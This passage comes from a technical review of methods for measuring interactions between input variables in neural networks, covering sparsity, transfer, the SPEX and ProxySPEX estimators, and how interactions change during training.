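The theorem's bound is very high for this network, so this example doesn't contradict it. Ren and colleagues list large OR relationships as an exception to sparsity, saying that they break the condition on large groups, but this one meets the condition with M = 9. A much smaller M would exclude the example, and the finding that large groups had little effect suggests that a smaller M might often be realistic.

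Sparsity also does not require all the conditions. The sentences whose average output did not rise steadily as words were added still had only 43 to 80 salient interactions on average. The average output for "never fails to impress" does not rise steadily either. It is 0 with one word, −1 with two and 2 with three. Negation can easily cause such a dip, since adding "never" to "impress" lowers the output.

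Parity is a more extreme exception. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of the ten words stay and −1 when an even number do. Each dividend then has size 2^k, where k is the number of words in the group, and 386 of them are more than 5% of the size of the largest. Ren and colleagues also mention periodic functions and random noise in the outputs. They regard parity as unrepresentative of classification because it involves no inference patterns.

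### Dividing the output between AND and OR

The group's later work shortens the list further by dividing the outputs between AND and OR effects, as described earlier. For each masked input, the researchers write the two parts of the output v(T) as

v_AND(T) = v(T)/2 + γ_T and v_OR(T) = v(T)/2 − γ_T.

Each mask has one adjustable number γ_T, so a ten-word input has 1,024 of them. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise the sum of the effects' absolute values, and the researchers keep the effects above a threshold.

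If every γ_T equals v(T)/2, the whole output goes into the AND part and the effects are the ordinary dividends. The total for the best division is therefore never larger than the total for the dividends.

The search would produce many zeros even for a meaningless table of outputs. Ten words give 1,023 possible AND effects and 1,023 possible OR effects, but there are only 1,023 outputs to match once we fix the output for the fully masked input. A problem of this form always has a best solution with no more nonzero effects than outputs, so at least half of the 2,046 effects can be exactly zero whatever the network outputs.

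Trained networks give much sparser results than this guaranteed half. Zhang and colleagues give a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input. Running the same search on random outputs, or on an untrained network, would show how much of the additional sparsity comes from training.

Allowing a small error in each output also shortens the list. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) allow an error of up to 2% of the difference between the full output and the fully masked output. These errors can add up, because the dividend of six words adds and subtracts 64 outputs. Changing each output by 2% of that difference can change the dividend by as much as 1.28 times the difference.

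Allowing some error is reasonable because noise in the outputs can create large false interactions among many words. But the same allowance could remove a real high-order interaction, so if an extraction finds none, the allowance may be part of the reason.

Some of the checks on these lists are also weaker than they seem. Chen and colleagues found that the sum of all the extracted interactions closely matched BERT's outputs. But the extraction keeps the difference within the allowed error, so the match was guaranteed, and it doesn't show how closely the salient interactions alone match the outputs.

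Zhang and colleagues tested sparsity on four combinations of language model and dataset. For each combination, they plotted the interactions from 20 inputs together and divided them all by the largest. If one input has much stronger interactions than the other 19, most of the interactions from those 19 will look close to zero, even if each of those inputs has many interactions of similar size.

The theorem doesn't automatically apply once the output is split into AND and OR parts. Ren and colleagues checked its conditions on the network's whole output, but the AND effects come from only part of it, which may not meet those conditions. The argument for sparse OR effects has a similar gap. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) proves that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if masked and unmasked variables swap roles. From this, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference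 Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) infers that a few OR interactions can approximate the OR part of the output.

After the swap, however, the conditions must hold in the opposite direction, as variables are removed from the full input. The two directions can give very different results, since a function with a single AND interaction may need many OR interactions.

### The same network, two different lists

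The search for the shortest list doesn't have a unique answer. The phrase had two mixtures with the same minimal total, and Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network. They ran the search twice on one BERT model and one sentence, starting from different values of γ, and kept the 100 largest AND interactions and the 100 largest OR interactions from each run. The two runs ended with similar totals, but their lists shared only 21% of interactions.

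This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call these interactions the network's inference patterns, since neither the network nor the sentence had changed. Li and Zhang usually start the search from zero, which makes the list repeatable but doesn't make it the right one. Ordinary dividends don't have this problem because they are unique.

Chen and colleagues respond by preferring interactions that appear in several networks trained for the same task. They argue that these interactions are more likely to reflect something about the task, while one found in a single network may result from overfitting.

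### Do interactions transfer?

Transfer can mean that the same interaction appears in different inputs, or that it appears in different networks given the same input. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) tested both kinds of transfer, and whether interactions help tell categories apart. It found transferable interactions in all the networks it examined.

Ren and colleagues illustrate how interactions transfer across inputs with a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. They used the labelled parts of each motorbike as input variables. The interaction between "light" and "front wheel" was positive in all five motorbikes shown, ranging from 1.72 to 1.96. The interaction among the front wheel, back frame and middle frame was negative, ranging from −1.23 to −0.84. The effects are consistent, but these are illustrative examples.

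The comparison was possible because every motorbike had the same labelled parts. Sentences don't usually have matching parts, so it's less clear when two sentences contain the same interaction. Two reviews might both contain "never" and "fails", but the rest of the text can change how those words interact.

Ren and colleagues also argue that interactions must transfer, because the total number of patterns in the network would be enormous if each input had its own set of salient interactions. But neither sparsity nor exact matching limits that total. A thousand sentences with 50 different interactions each would have 50,000 interactions. The theorem does not rule this out, so only experiments can settle whether interactions transfer.

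For transfer across networks, Chen and colleagues compared three pairs:

- BERT-base and BERT-large, on the sentiment of film reviews
- LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, on predicting the next word
- ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on recognising the handwritten digit 3.

They measured what share of each network's strongest interactions the other network also had. On all three tasks, their new method found more shared interactions than the earlier search for the shortest list. Interactions among a few variables were more likely to be shared than those among many.

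The higher overlap is partly built into the method. For each group of variables, the main part of the objective it minimizes counts only the largest effect across the networks. If one network has an effect of 3 and the other an effect of 2, they add 3 to the objective when both effects belong to the same group and 5 when they belong to different groups. The method also divides the networks' outputs between AND and OR in similar ways. It therefore chooses lists that agree wherever the outputs make this possible.

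That is a reasonable way to choose between equally accurate lists, but it makes the overlap hard to interpret. A comparison with an untrained network, or one trained for a different task, would show how much overlap the method can produce between networks that have little in common. Chance may also explain some of the greater overlap among small groups. Ten variables form only 45 pairs but 252 groups of five, so two lists are more likely to share a pair by accident.

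Zhang and colleagues counted an interaction as shared if a second language model also had it and it changed the output in the same direction in both models. Shared interactions usually made up more than half of the total strength of the interactions that survived fine-tuning. Almost none of the interactions that fine-tuning removed were shared.

The same measure gave very different results for the two sets, which is hard to dismiss. However, the measure can't distinguish changes in the network from changes in the extraction. An interaction counts as removed if it is missing from a later list, but it may be missing only because the search divided the outputs differently. Such unstable interactions would also be unlikely to appear in a second model.

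Even a perfect overlap would show only that the networks respond similarly to masked inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that ResNet-20 and VGG-16 share so many interactions because well-trained networks converge on an ultimate set for the task. Two accurate digit classifiers may also share interactions simply because they give similar outputs for digits with the same parts masked.

### Are they inference patterns?

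*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) treats salient interactions as primitive inference patterns, citing research on their sparsity, exact matching of outputs and transfer. The group reasons that a short list of interactions would be unlikely to match so many outputs, and to reappear in other inputs and networks, unless it described something real about the network.

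It does describe something real, namely how the output responds to masking. But a short list of interactions doesn't have to correspond to separate patterns. Suppose each of ten words closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the current output and 1. With m words present, the output is

1 − 0.9^m.

The ten single words have effects of 0.1, the 45 pairs have interactions of −0.01, and each group of three has an interaction of only 0.001. A threshold of 5% of the largest effect leaves 55 salient interactions, about as many as Ren and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B. These add up to 0.55 for the full input, where the true output is 0.65. The function follows a single rule of diminishing returns, with no phrases or special pairs of words, but this rule appears in the list of interactions as 45 separate pair effects.

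Parity shows the opposite mismatch, since a short program could check whether the number of words is odd, but the list of interactions is long. Ren and colleagues' statement that parity involves no inference patterns makes sense only if an inference pattern has to be an interaction. The number of interactions depends on how easily AND and OR terms can express a function, so a rule that is short in another form may need a long list.

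Networks can also compute the same function in different ways. The small ReLU network for the phrase had one unit for each combination of words, and the weights on the units' outputs were the dividends. Here is another network with the same eight outputs:

f = −ReLU(a − b − c) − ReLU(b − a − c) + 2·ReLU(c − a − b) + ReLU(a + b − c − 1) − 2·ReLU(a + c − b − 1) − 2·ReLU(b + c − a − 1) + 2·ReLU(a + b + c − 2).

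Each unit responds to exactly one masked version of the phrase. The fourth, for example, equals 1 for "never fails" and 0 for everything else, including the full phrase. This network is a lookup table, and the numbers outside its units are its outputs. Nothing in it corresponds to the pair's interaction of 3, which should stay active when "impress" is present. Both networks have the same seven dividends, but the dividends describe only the other network's units.

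*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network for which the stronger claim is true. Each unit depends on a particular group of variables and outputs zero if any of them is missing. The unit combines the values of selected earlier units and multiplies the result by 0 unless all of those units are active. The network's output is a weighted sum of its units, so the dividend of a group is the weighted sum of the units that depend on exactly that group. This makes it possible to read the interactions from the units and calculate exact Shapley values in one forward pass.

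An ordinary network has no such constraint. To test whether it computes a particular interaction, researchers would have to look for an internal quantity that is active only when all the words in the group are present, then change that quantity and see whether the output changes by the expected amount.

The group's own papers contain several similar reservations. Ren and colleagues write that it is still hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network. They list distinguishing memorisation from logical reasoning as an unsolved problem, that is, distinguishing the lookup table from a network that has learned negation. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the interactions from earlier methods as faithful primitives, because those methods didn't ensure that the interactions would transfer. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges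 that no theory guarantees that interactions match human concepts.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) describes interactions as a projection of the patterns the network actually uses. It accepts that other representations are possible and that the explanation isn't fully equivalent to the network's true function. This position is easier to defend than the claim that interactions are the network's basic units of inference. On this view, a short list of interactions summarizes how the network responds to masking.

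## Can interactions be found in long inputs and large models?

Computing exact dividends for a 100-word input would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, runs of the network. A larger network needs more compute for each run but doesn't change the number of runs, so input length is usually the harder problem.

Scoring only small groups reduces the number of scores, but still leaves too many for long inputs. With n variables, the number of groups of up to d variables grows roughly as n^d. For 100 words and groups of up to five, there are about 79 million groups to score. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that go through the whole list of groups are practical only up to about 20 variables.

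### Estimating every small group

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) describes seven algorithms that estimate interaction indices from a limited number of model runs. SHAP-IQ draws random masks and uses each output in the estimate for every group. SVARM-IQ also averages outputs, but first sorts the masks by how many variables they keep. KernelSHAP-IQ fits the scores by weighted regression, as KernelSHAP does for single variables.

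No algorithm was best on all 100 benchmark problems. Regression usually did best at explaining single predictions, but became less accurate when large groups had the strongest interactions. SVARM-IQ did best on problems such as valuing training data, where the number of items kept has a large effect by itself.

All these algorithms still estimate a separate score for every group up to the chosen order. To handle a 100-word input, a method has to find the few large interactions without listing all the others.

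### Parities instead of dividends

An earlier algorithm, the sparse Möbius transform, searches for large dividends directly. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a practical option because it scales only as nK log n when there are K salient interactions. But Kang and colleagues, some of whom developed it, report that it fails in practice because dividends amplify noise in the outputs.

Their newer method, SPEX, uses Fourier coefficients instead. These describe the same outputs as

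v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over every group T.

In the sum that gives v(S), the coefficient F(T) is added when the mask keeps an even number of the words in T and subtracted when it keeps an odd number. F(T) is the average of v(S) over all masks, with a minus sign on v(S) wherever the mask keeps an odd number of the words in T.

For "never fails to impress", the coefficient is 11/8 for the pair "never" and "fails" and −5/8 for all three words. The other six coefficients, including the constant (the one for the empty group), are all −1/8. Keeping only the constant and the two large coefficients gives an R² of 0.97. By contrast, all seven dividends have an absolute value of at least 1.

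If each output has an independent error of typical size σ, a Fourier coefficient has an error of σ/√(2ⁿ), since it averages all 2ⁿ outputs. For ten words, that is σ/32, compared with 32σ for the ten-word dividend. The coefficients are also smaller than the dividends, so this comparison exaggerates their advantage. The dividend of the largest group is exactly (−2)ⁿ times its Fourier coefficient, so the signal and the noise grow by the same factor.

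The noise is equally large in every coefficient, so one threshold can separate large coefficients from noise. The error from discarding the small ones is also easy to calculate, because the total squared error in the outputs is 2ⁿ times the total squared error in the coefficients. Discarding small dividends, however, can cause a large error, since many of them can add up in the same output.

After finding the large coefficients, SPEX can convert them into dividends with

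I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over every T ⊇ S.

For "never" and "fails", this gives 4 × (11/8 − 5/8) = 3, as before. The Banzhaf interaction index is simpler still, at (−2)^|S| F(S), which gives 5.5 for the pair. (An appendix to *ProxySPEX* prints −2F(S) for groups of every size, but that is correct only for single variables.)

### Finding the large coefficients

SPEX chooses its masks so that their outputs reveal which groups have large coefficients. For example, one masked version of the phrase could contain no words and another only "impress". Half the sum of their outputs equals the sum of the coefficients of all groups without "impress", and half their difference equals the sum for all groups with it. Each of these sums of coefficients is called a bin.

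Switching one word in both versions, from masked to kept or from kept to masked, reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that word.

| Word switched | Words that stay in the two versions | Outputs | Half the sum | Half the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none; impress | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| never | never; never, impress | −1, −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| fails | fails; fails, impress | −1, −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
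| impress | impress; none | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The half-sum changes sign when we switch "never" or "fails", but not when we switch "impress". If one large coefficient dominates that bin, it must belong to the pair "never" and "fails". The half-difference changes sign when we switch any of the three words, so its large coefficient must belong to the whole phrase. After correcting the signs and averaging each column, we get 1.25 and −0.75, close to the true values of 1.375 and −0.625.

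Together, these two estimates correctly predict an output of 2 for the full phrase, even though no run contained both "never" and "fails". We could make this prediction only because we assumed that each bin had one large coefficient. A network with different outputs for "never fails" and the full phrase would produce the same table, but the prediction would be wrong.

For longer inputs, SPEX replaces "impress" with eight random sets of words. It makes one mask for each possible selection of these sets, keeping the words that belong to an odd number of the selected sets. This gives 2⁸ = 256 masks and 256 bins. A coefficient's bin depends on whether its group shares an odd or even number of words with each of the eight sets.

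Two large coefficients can still land in the same bin, so SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent collections of random sets. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in a given collection, and about a 97% chance of being alone in at least one. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from its bins in the other collections. This often leaves another coefficient alone in a bin, and SPEX continues until it finds no more.

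Switching 100 words one at a time would take 100 extra rounds per collection. SPEX instead switches sets of words chosen using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Each change of sign shows that the unknown group contains an odd number of the switched words. The code is designed so that the signs identify a small group even if noise makes some of them wrong. With the paper's setting of t = 5, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the words in the group and the wrong signs total at most five, for example three words and two wrong signs.

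The total number of runs is approximately C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n, where C is the number of collections and b is the number of random sets in each. For 100 words, that is

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ 100 ≈ 25,500.

The actual number of runs is 31,488, because the available code requires 40 switched sets plus the unswitched round, and 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488. Inputs of 974 to 1,992 words need 43,008 runs, so making the input ten times longer increases the number of runs by about 37%. The masks are all fixed in advance, so the runs can happen in parallel.

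### How well does SPEX predict masked outputs?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews (Sentiment), questions about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage (DROP). DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. The table compares the average R² of SPEX with the best results from methods that score only single variables and from methods that list every group up to a chosen order.

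| Dataset and input length | SPEX | Best single-variable method | Best listing method | Coefficients SPEX found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too costly | 114 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly | 73 |
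| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly | 36 |

SPEX does about as well as the listing methods on short inputs and keeps working on inputs where they require too much computation. As reviews get longer, though, it finds fewer coefficients and its R² falls. Kang and colleagues emphasise that a few coefficients, sometimes fewer than the number of words, can still predict the outputs well. But the falling R² suggests that SPEX also misses more in long reviews, perhaps because many small effects look like noise. On the longest DROP passages, its coefficients leave almost half of the variation unexplained.

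The researchers also used each explanation to choose which inputs to remove and measured how much the model's output changed. On inputs of 32 to 63 variables, SPEX matched second-order methods on Sentiment and beat every other method on the two question-answering datasets. On longer inputs, it beat the single-variable methods.

In HotpotQA, people also labelled the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in the ten strongest interactions had these labels. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of runs they tried. For one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. However, the labels show what a person would need to answer the question, and a model could get the answer another way.

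### Different models, different mistakes

When GPT-4o mini got the modified trolley problem wrong, SHAP attributed the error to the word "trolley", while SPEX attributed it to a combination of four words. Kang and colleagues gave the same problem to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time, but its errors apparently had different causes.

In the last sentence of the problem, pulling the lever may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". This is another reason not to pull it, so it should help the model answer correctly. SHAP gave negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave negative individual effects to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet".

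When the researchers deleted the last sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. Deletion is a fairer test than the synonym replacements for GPT-4o mini, but the result clearly favours SPEX over SHAP only if the SHAP scores for the whole sentence have a positive sum, which Kang and colleagues don't report.

Both methods need a number from the model, not just its answer. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". If a provider shows only the chosen answer, users would have to estimate these probabilities by running each of the thousands of masked prompts many times.

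### ProxySPEX: learning the outputs with trees

About 30,000 runs for one explanation is too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that groups of variables with strong interactions usually contain smaller groups that also interact strongly. They measure how often this holds with the direct subset rate. For each group with one of the k largest Fourier coefficients, they form smaller groups by removing one variable at a time. The rate is the average share of these smaller groups whose coefficients are also among the k largest.

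On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the rate was consistently above 80%. Single words can inflate this figure. The only direct subset of a single word is the empty group, whose coefficient is the constant, so if the constant is among the largest coefficients, every single-word coefficient scores 100%. For example, if 150 of the 200 largest coefficients then belonged to single words, the rate would be at least 75% regardless of the pairs. A rate computed only for groups of two or more variables would be more informative.

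ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the word "never" is kept, and predicts a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Running the trees takes almost no compute compared with running a language model.

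The program can then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Suppose a tree asks about "never" and then "fails", and predicts the average of the phrase's outputs with and without "impress". It predicts 1 if both words are masked, −1.5 if only one stays and 1.5 if both stay. The coefficient for the pair is

(1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 11/8,

which is exactly right. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. In the tests, about 200 were enough to predict almost as well as the full set. An optional regression on the original outputs then adjusts their sizes.

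On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same R². Including the time to fit the trees, it was about three times faster than SPEX with DistilBERT and five times faster with the larger image–text model CLIP.

Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear fit that sets many of the single-variable scores to zero. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful on average. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs, while LASSO levelled off because it can't represent interactions. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO.

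The tenfold saving may not hold for much longer inputs. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 variables. For 1,000 variables, the upper figure would be about 80,000, more than the standard number for SPEX. It's also unclear which models they used for the question-answering tests, because the main text names Llama models with eight billion parameters but the appendix names one with three billion.

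### Interactions inside a network

The same methods can explain the effects of removing parts of a model, as well as words from its input. Butler and colleagues used the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parallel parts of its attention layers, as variables. They switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, then scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. The set function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history.

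The researchers studied three groups of three layers each, at the beginning, middle and end of the model. Each group has 96 attention heads, and they tested 5,000 random combinations per group, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used LASSO and ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random choices. With so few questions, each is worth almost a percentage point, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

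Interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Changing heads comes closer to explaining how the network works than masking words does, because the heads are part of the network. But it doesn't show what the heads compute or why they interact.

In another study, the variables were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each run trained a new classifier on a random half of the images. Butler and colleagues reused the results of 300,000 such runs from earlier research, which was possible because ProxySPEX doesn't require specially designed masks. For a given test image, they found redundant training images that looked alike, as well as images from different classes that were more useful together than separately.

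### Faster extraction and tensor networks

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) try to fix two weaknesses of ProxySPEX. First, extracting Fourier coefficients becomes slow for deep trees, since a tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ of them. Second, even a perfect extraction gives the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network.

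The ProxySHAP method calculates the chosen interaction index directly from the trees. Each path through a tree is a rule that applies only when certain variables stay and certain others are masked, and a simple formula gives the rule's interactions. To correct for the trees' errors, ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions of the difference between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions. Because the index is linear, adding these estimates to the trees' interactions gives the network's interactions, apart from the sampling error in the correction.

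That error can be larger than the one the correction is meant to fix. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of variables and k is the highest order of interaction. For three-way interactions among 100 variables, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 runs.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. Many of these datasets were tables, and the models explained on them were often boosted trees, which favours a method that uses trees. The researchers acknowledge this and report that the advantage remained for other models, including language and image models. On 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 variables each, ProxySHAP explained CLIP better than ProxySPEX did. The correction made the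 calculation about ten times slower on these pairs without improving the result.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) replaces the trees with a tensor network, which represents a huge table of outputs as a combination of much smaller tables. In the simplest kind, a chain, each variable has two small matrices, one for when it is kept and one for when it is masked. Multiplying the matrices that match a given mask produces the output for that mask. With 10 × 10 matrices, a chain for 100 variables stores about 20,000 numbers instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

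Averaging over all masks is also easy, because we can average each variable's two matrices before multiplying. Shapley values need different weights for masks of different sizes. Heidari and colleagues account for these weights by evaluating the network at several settings and solving a small system of equations. On standard tabular datasets, their method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy. The calculation is exact only for the tensor network, so its accuracy depends on how well small tables can describe the model.

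*TT-FSI* (2026) uses a similar chain of matrices to calculate Faith-Shap scores. The usual formula requires on the order of n^k × 2ⁿ operations for scores up to order k.

These approximations are unnecessary when the input is divided into a few large units. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five components of the instructions given to a language-model agent, which have only 32 combinations, and calculates all their interactions exactly. The pattern of interference between components reversed between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In 183 cases, a component helped more when others were already present, so adding the best component one at a time can miss the best combination. Exact calculation with so few units is possible even for a large model, but it can't reveal interactions between words inside a component.

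### When sparsity or hierarchy fails

SPEX works poorly if too many coefficients are large. With 1,000 large coefficients instead of 100, each would have only about a 2% chance of being alone in its bin in a given collection. SPEX would then have few coefficients to start from, and subtracting them would rarely leave others alone in their bins. More bins would help, but adding one random set to each collection doubles the number of runs.

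ProxySPEX can fail even when there are few large coefficients. Butler and colleagues created a function with ten random interactions of five variables each and no interactions among fewer variables. Boosted trees predicted this function poorly, but they did well on a similar one that also included all the smaller groups.

The phrase shows why. Its two largest coefficients belong to a pair and the triple, so its direct subset rate for k = 2 is only 1/6. A tree that uses only "never" explains less than 1% of the variation in the outputs, but adding "fails" raises this to 81%. The program adds words to a tree one at a time, so in a long review, it may skip "never" and miss how much adding "fails" next would help.

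In both cases, a low R² on new random masks would reveal the problem. But a high R² doesn't guarantee that the explanation works for the original input. Suppose an output rises by 1 only when ten particular words all stay. This is a single dividend, but its Fourier representation has 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. (The parity function from the previous section is the reverse, with hundreds of large dividends but a single Fourier coefficient.)

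If each word has a 50% chance of being kept, an effect that needs ten words together appears in only about one run in 1,024. SPEX and ProxySPEX could therefore miss the effect with almost no reduction in R², even though it is present in the original input. Thies and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing the number of words to keep uniformly at random, so about 6% of the masks for a 100-word input keep at least 95 words. A simple check for any of these methods is to compare the explanation's prediction for the full input with the model's output, which takes only one run.

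## What have interactions shown about how networks learn and make mistakes?

The three words have the same Shapley values in the network f for "never fails to impress" and in the additive network g, but only f depends on combinations of words. The absolute values of f's dividends add up to 4 at order one, 9 at order two and 5 at order three. For g, they add up to 2 at order one and 0 at higher orders. Attribution scores can't provide this breakdown by order, which researchers need to tell whether training makes a network rely on simple or complicated combinations.

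Quanshi Zhang is a co-author of every study in this section, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of the studies also extract AND and OR effects by searching for the shortest list of effects, and this search can return different lists for the same network.

### Interactions that vanish and return during training

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* tracks interactions during the training of image classifiers (AlexNet and VGG), two small BERT models and DGCNN, a network for three-dimensional shapes. At several points in training, the researchers took 50 test inputs per network and chose ten variables in each. For each order, they added up the absolute interaction effects that exceeded 3% of the average difference between the outputs for unmasked and fully masked inputs. They then rescaled the totals because outputs tend to grow during training.

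Interactions changed in a similar way in all the networks. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders, a shape the paper calls a spindle. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank towards zero, and low-order interactions came to hold most of the strength. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually increasing order.

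The spindle at the start of training arises largely because there are many more medium-sized groups of variables than small or large ones. Ten variables form 10 groups of one, 252 groups of five and one group of ten. In a table of independent random outputs, the groups of six would together have about 120 times the strength of the ten single variables. One would therefore expect roughly a spindle from a network that has learned nothing.

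To explain the second phase, the paper treats learning as a regression on one input. The targets y_S are the finished network's outputs on every masked version, and the weights w_T are the interactions at some earlier moment in training. The paper assumes that noise disturbs each interaction, with a variance that doubles for every added variable, since a dividend of k variables combines 2ᵏ outputs. Averaging over this noise gives the loss

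average over S of (y_S − Σ w_T)² + σ² Σ 2^|T| w_T²,

where the first inner sum runs over the groups T inside S and the second over all groups. The second term is a penalty that is twice as heavy for a pair as for a single variable, and 512 times as heavy for a group of ten. If the noise level σ² falls as training proceeds, the penalty fades and larger groups can appear. At σ² = 0, the solution is the finished network's own list of interactions.

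Each w_T in the solution is a weighted sum of the final interactions. The paper's main claim is that these weights are larger for small groups than for large ones, and that the ratio shrinks as σ² falls. It supports this with calculations for several numbers of variables, not a general proof.

Larger weights also don't guarantee a larger sum. With σ² = 1, the solution for the three-word phrase has a total strength of about 0.02 for the single words, 0.09 for the pairs and 0.03 for the triple. The single words are weakest because, for each word, the outputs of the four versions that keep it add up to zero. So whether small groups come first depends partly on what the finished network has learned.

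The paper reports that the theoretical and measured distributions match closely. But the calculation starts from the finished network's interactions, and the researchers chose σ² at each point in training to give the best match. The comparison therefore tests whether adjusting one number can reproduce the shape of the distribution, not whether the theory can predict it in advance. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the relation between σ² and training time is unclear. The paper offers even less theory for the first phase, which it describes only as the removal of random initial interactions on the way to the solution for a large σ².

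### The link to overfitting

The second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to widen. Loss measures how badly the network's predictions fit the correct labels, and a widening gap is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network learns details of its training data that don't help on new data. The paper suggests watching the interactions for individual training examples and treating a rise in high-order interactions as a warning.

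The increase in high-order interactions coincided with overfitting, but the researchers had deliberately made overfitting more pronounced by assigning random labels to 1% of the training images of digits and everyday objects, and to 5% of the bird photographs. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising something about that image, which could well require a combination of many patches. The increase might be smaller with clean labels.

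Some of what a network learns in the second phase can be useful even as the gap widens. According to the paper, networks learn useful and overfitted features at the same time, so the test loss can keep falling while the gap grows. Anyone with test data can measure the gap directly, and computing interactions takes 35 to 40 seconds per input, so they are worth computing only if they provide further information, such as which inputs the network has memorised.

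### The interaction bottleneck

The timing doesn't establish whether complicated interactions cause overfitting or merely accompany it. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence by changing which interactions a network learns, though they define "order" differently.

Their multi-order interaction, I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), always concerns two variables, i and j. It is the average of the four-output difference over all contexts in which exactly m other variables are present. The order m is the number of variables present in the context, not the number that interact. For "never" and "fails", the values at m = 0 and m = 1 are the 3 and 8 found earlier. Their average, 5.5, is the Shapley interaction index.

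I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains both i and j, each weighted by the chance that a random context of size m includes the group's other members. The pair's own dividend therefore counts fully at every order. In a network that computes only 3ab, the value for a and b is 3 whether the context is empty or complete, so a large value at a high order doesn't have to come from a large group.

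To compare orders, the researchers averaged the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and inputs. The average followed a U-shaped curve: it was high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the variables were present, and low when about half were. They call the dip the interaction bottleneck. A 2022 conference version reported it in convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, and the 2025 paper adds transformers for images and text and networks for three-dimensional shapes. The curve was U-shaped by the tenth pass through the training data and stayed that way until training ended.

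### Why middling contexts might be hard to learn

Deng and colleagues explain the dip by the number of possible contexts. With ten variables, two of them form the pair and eight are left. There is one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but there are 70 of size 4. Each context pushes the network's parameters in its own direction, and if these directions are unrelated, averaging 70 of them makes the push about √70, or 8.4, times weaker. Their formula for the learning strength of order m is

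F⁽ᵐ⁾ = constant × (n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m).

The square root requires the pushes to average out to zero and to be uncorrelated across contexts. The second condition is doubtful when two contexts share most of their variables.

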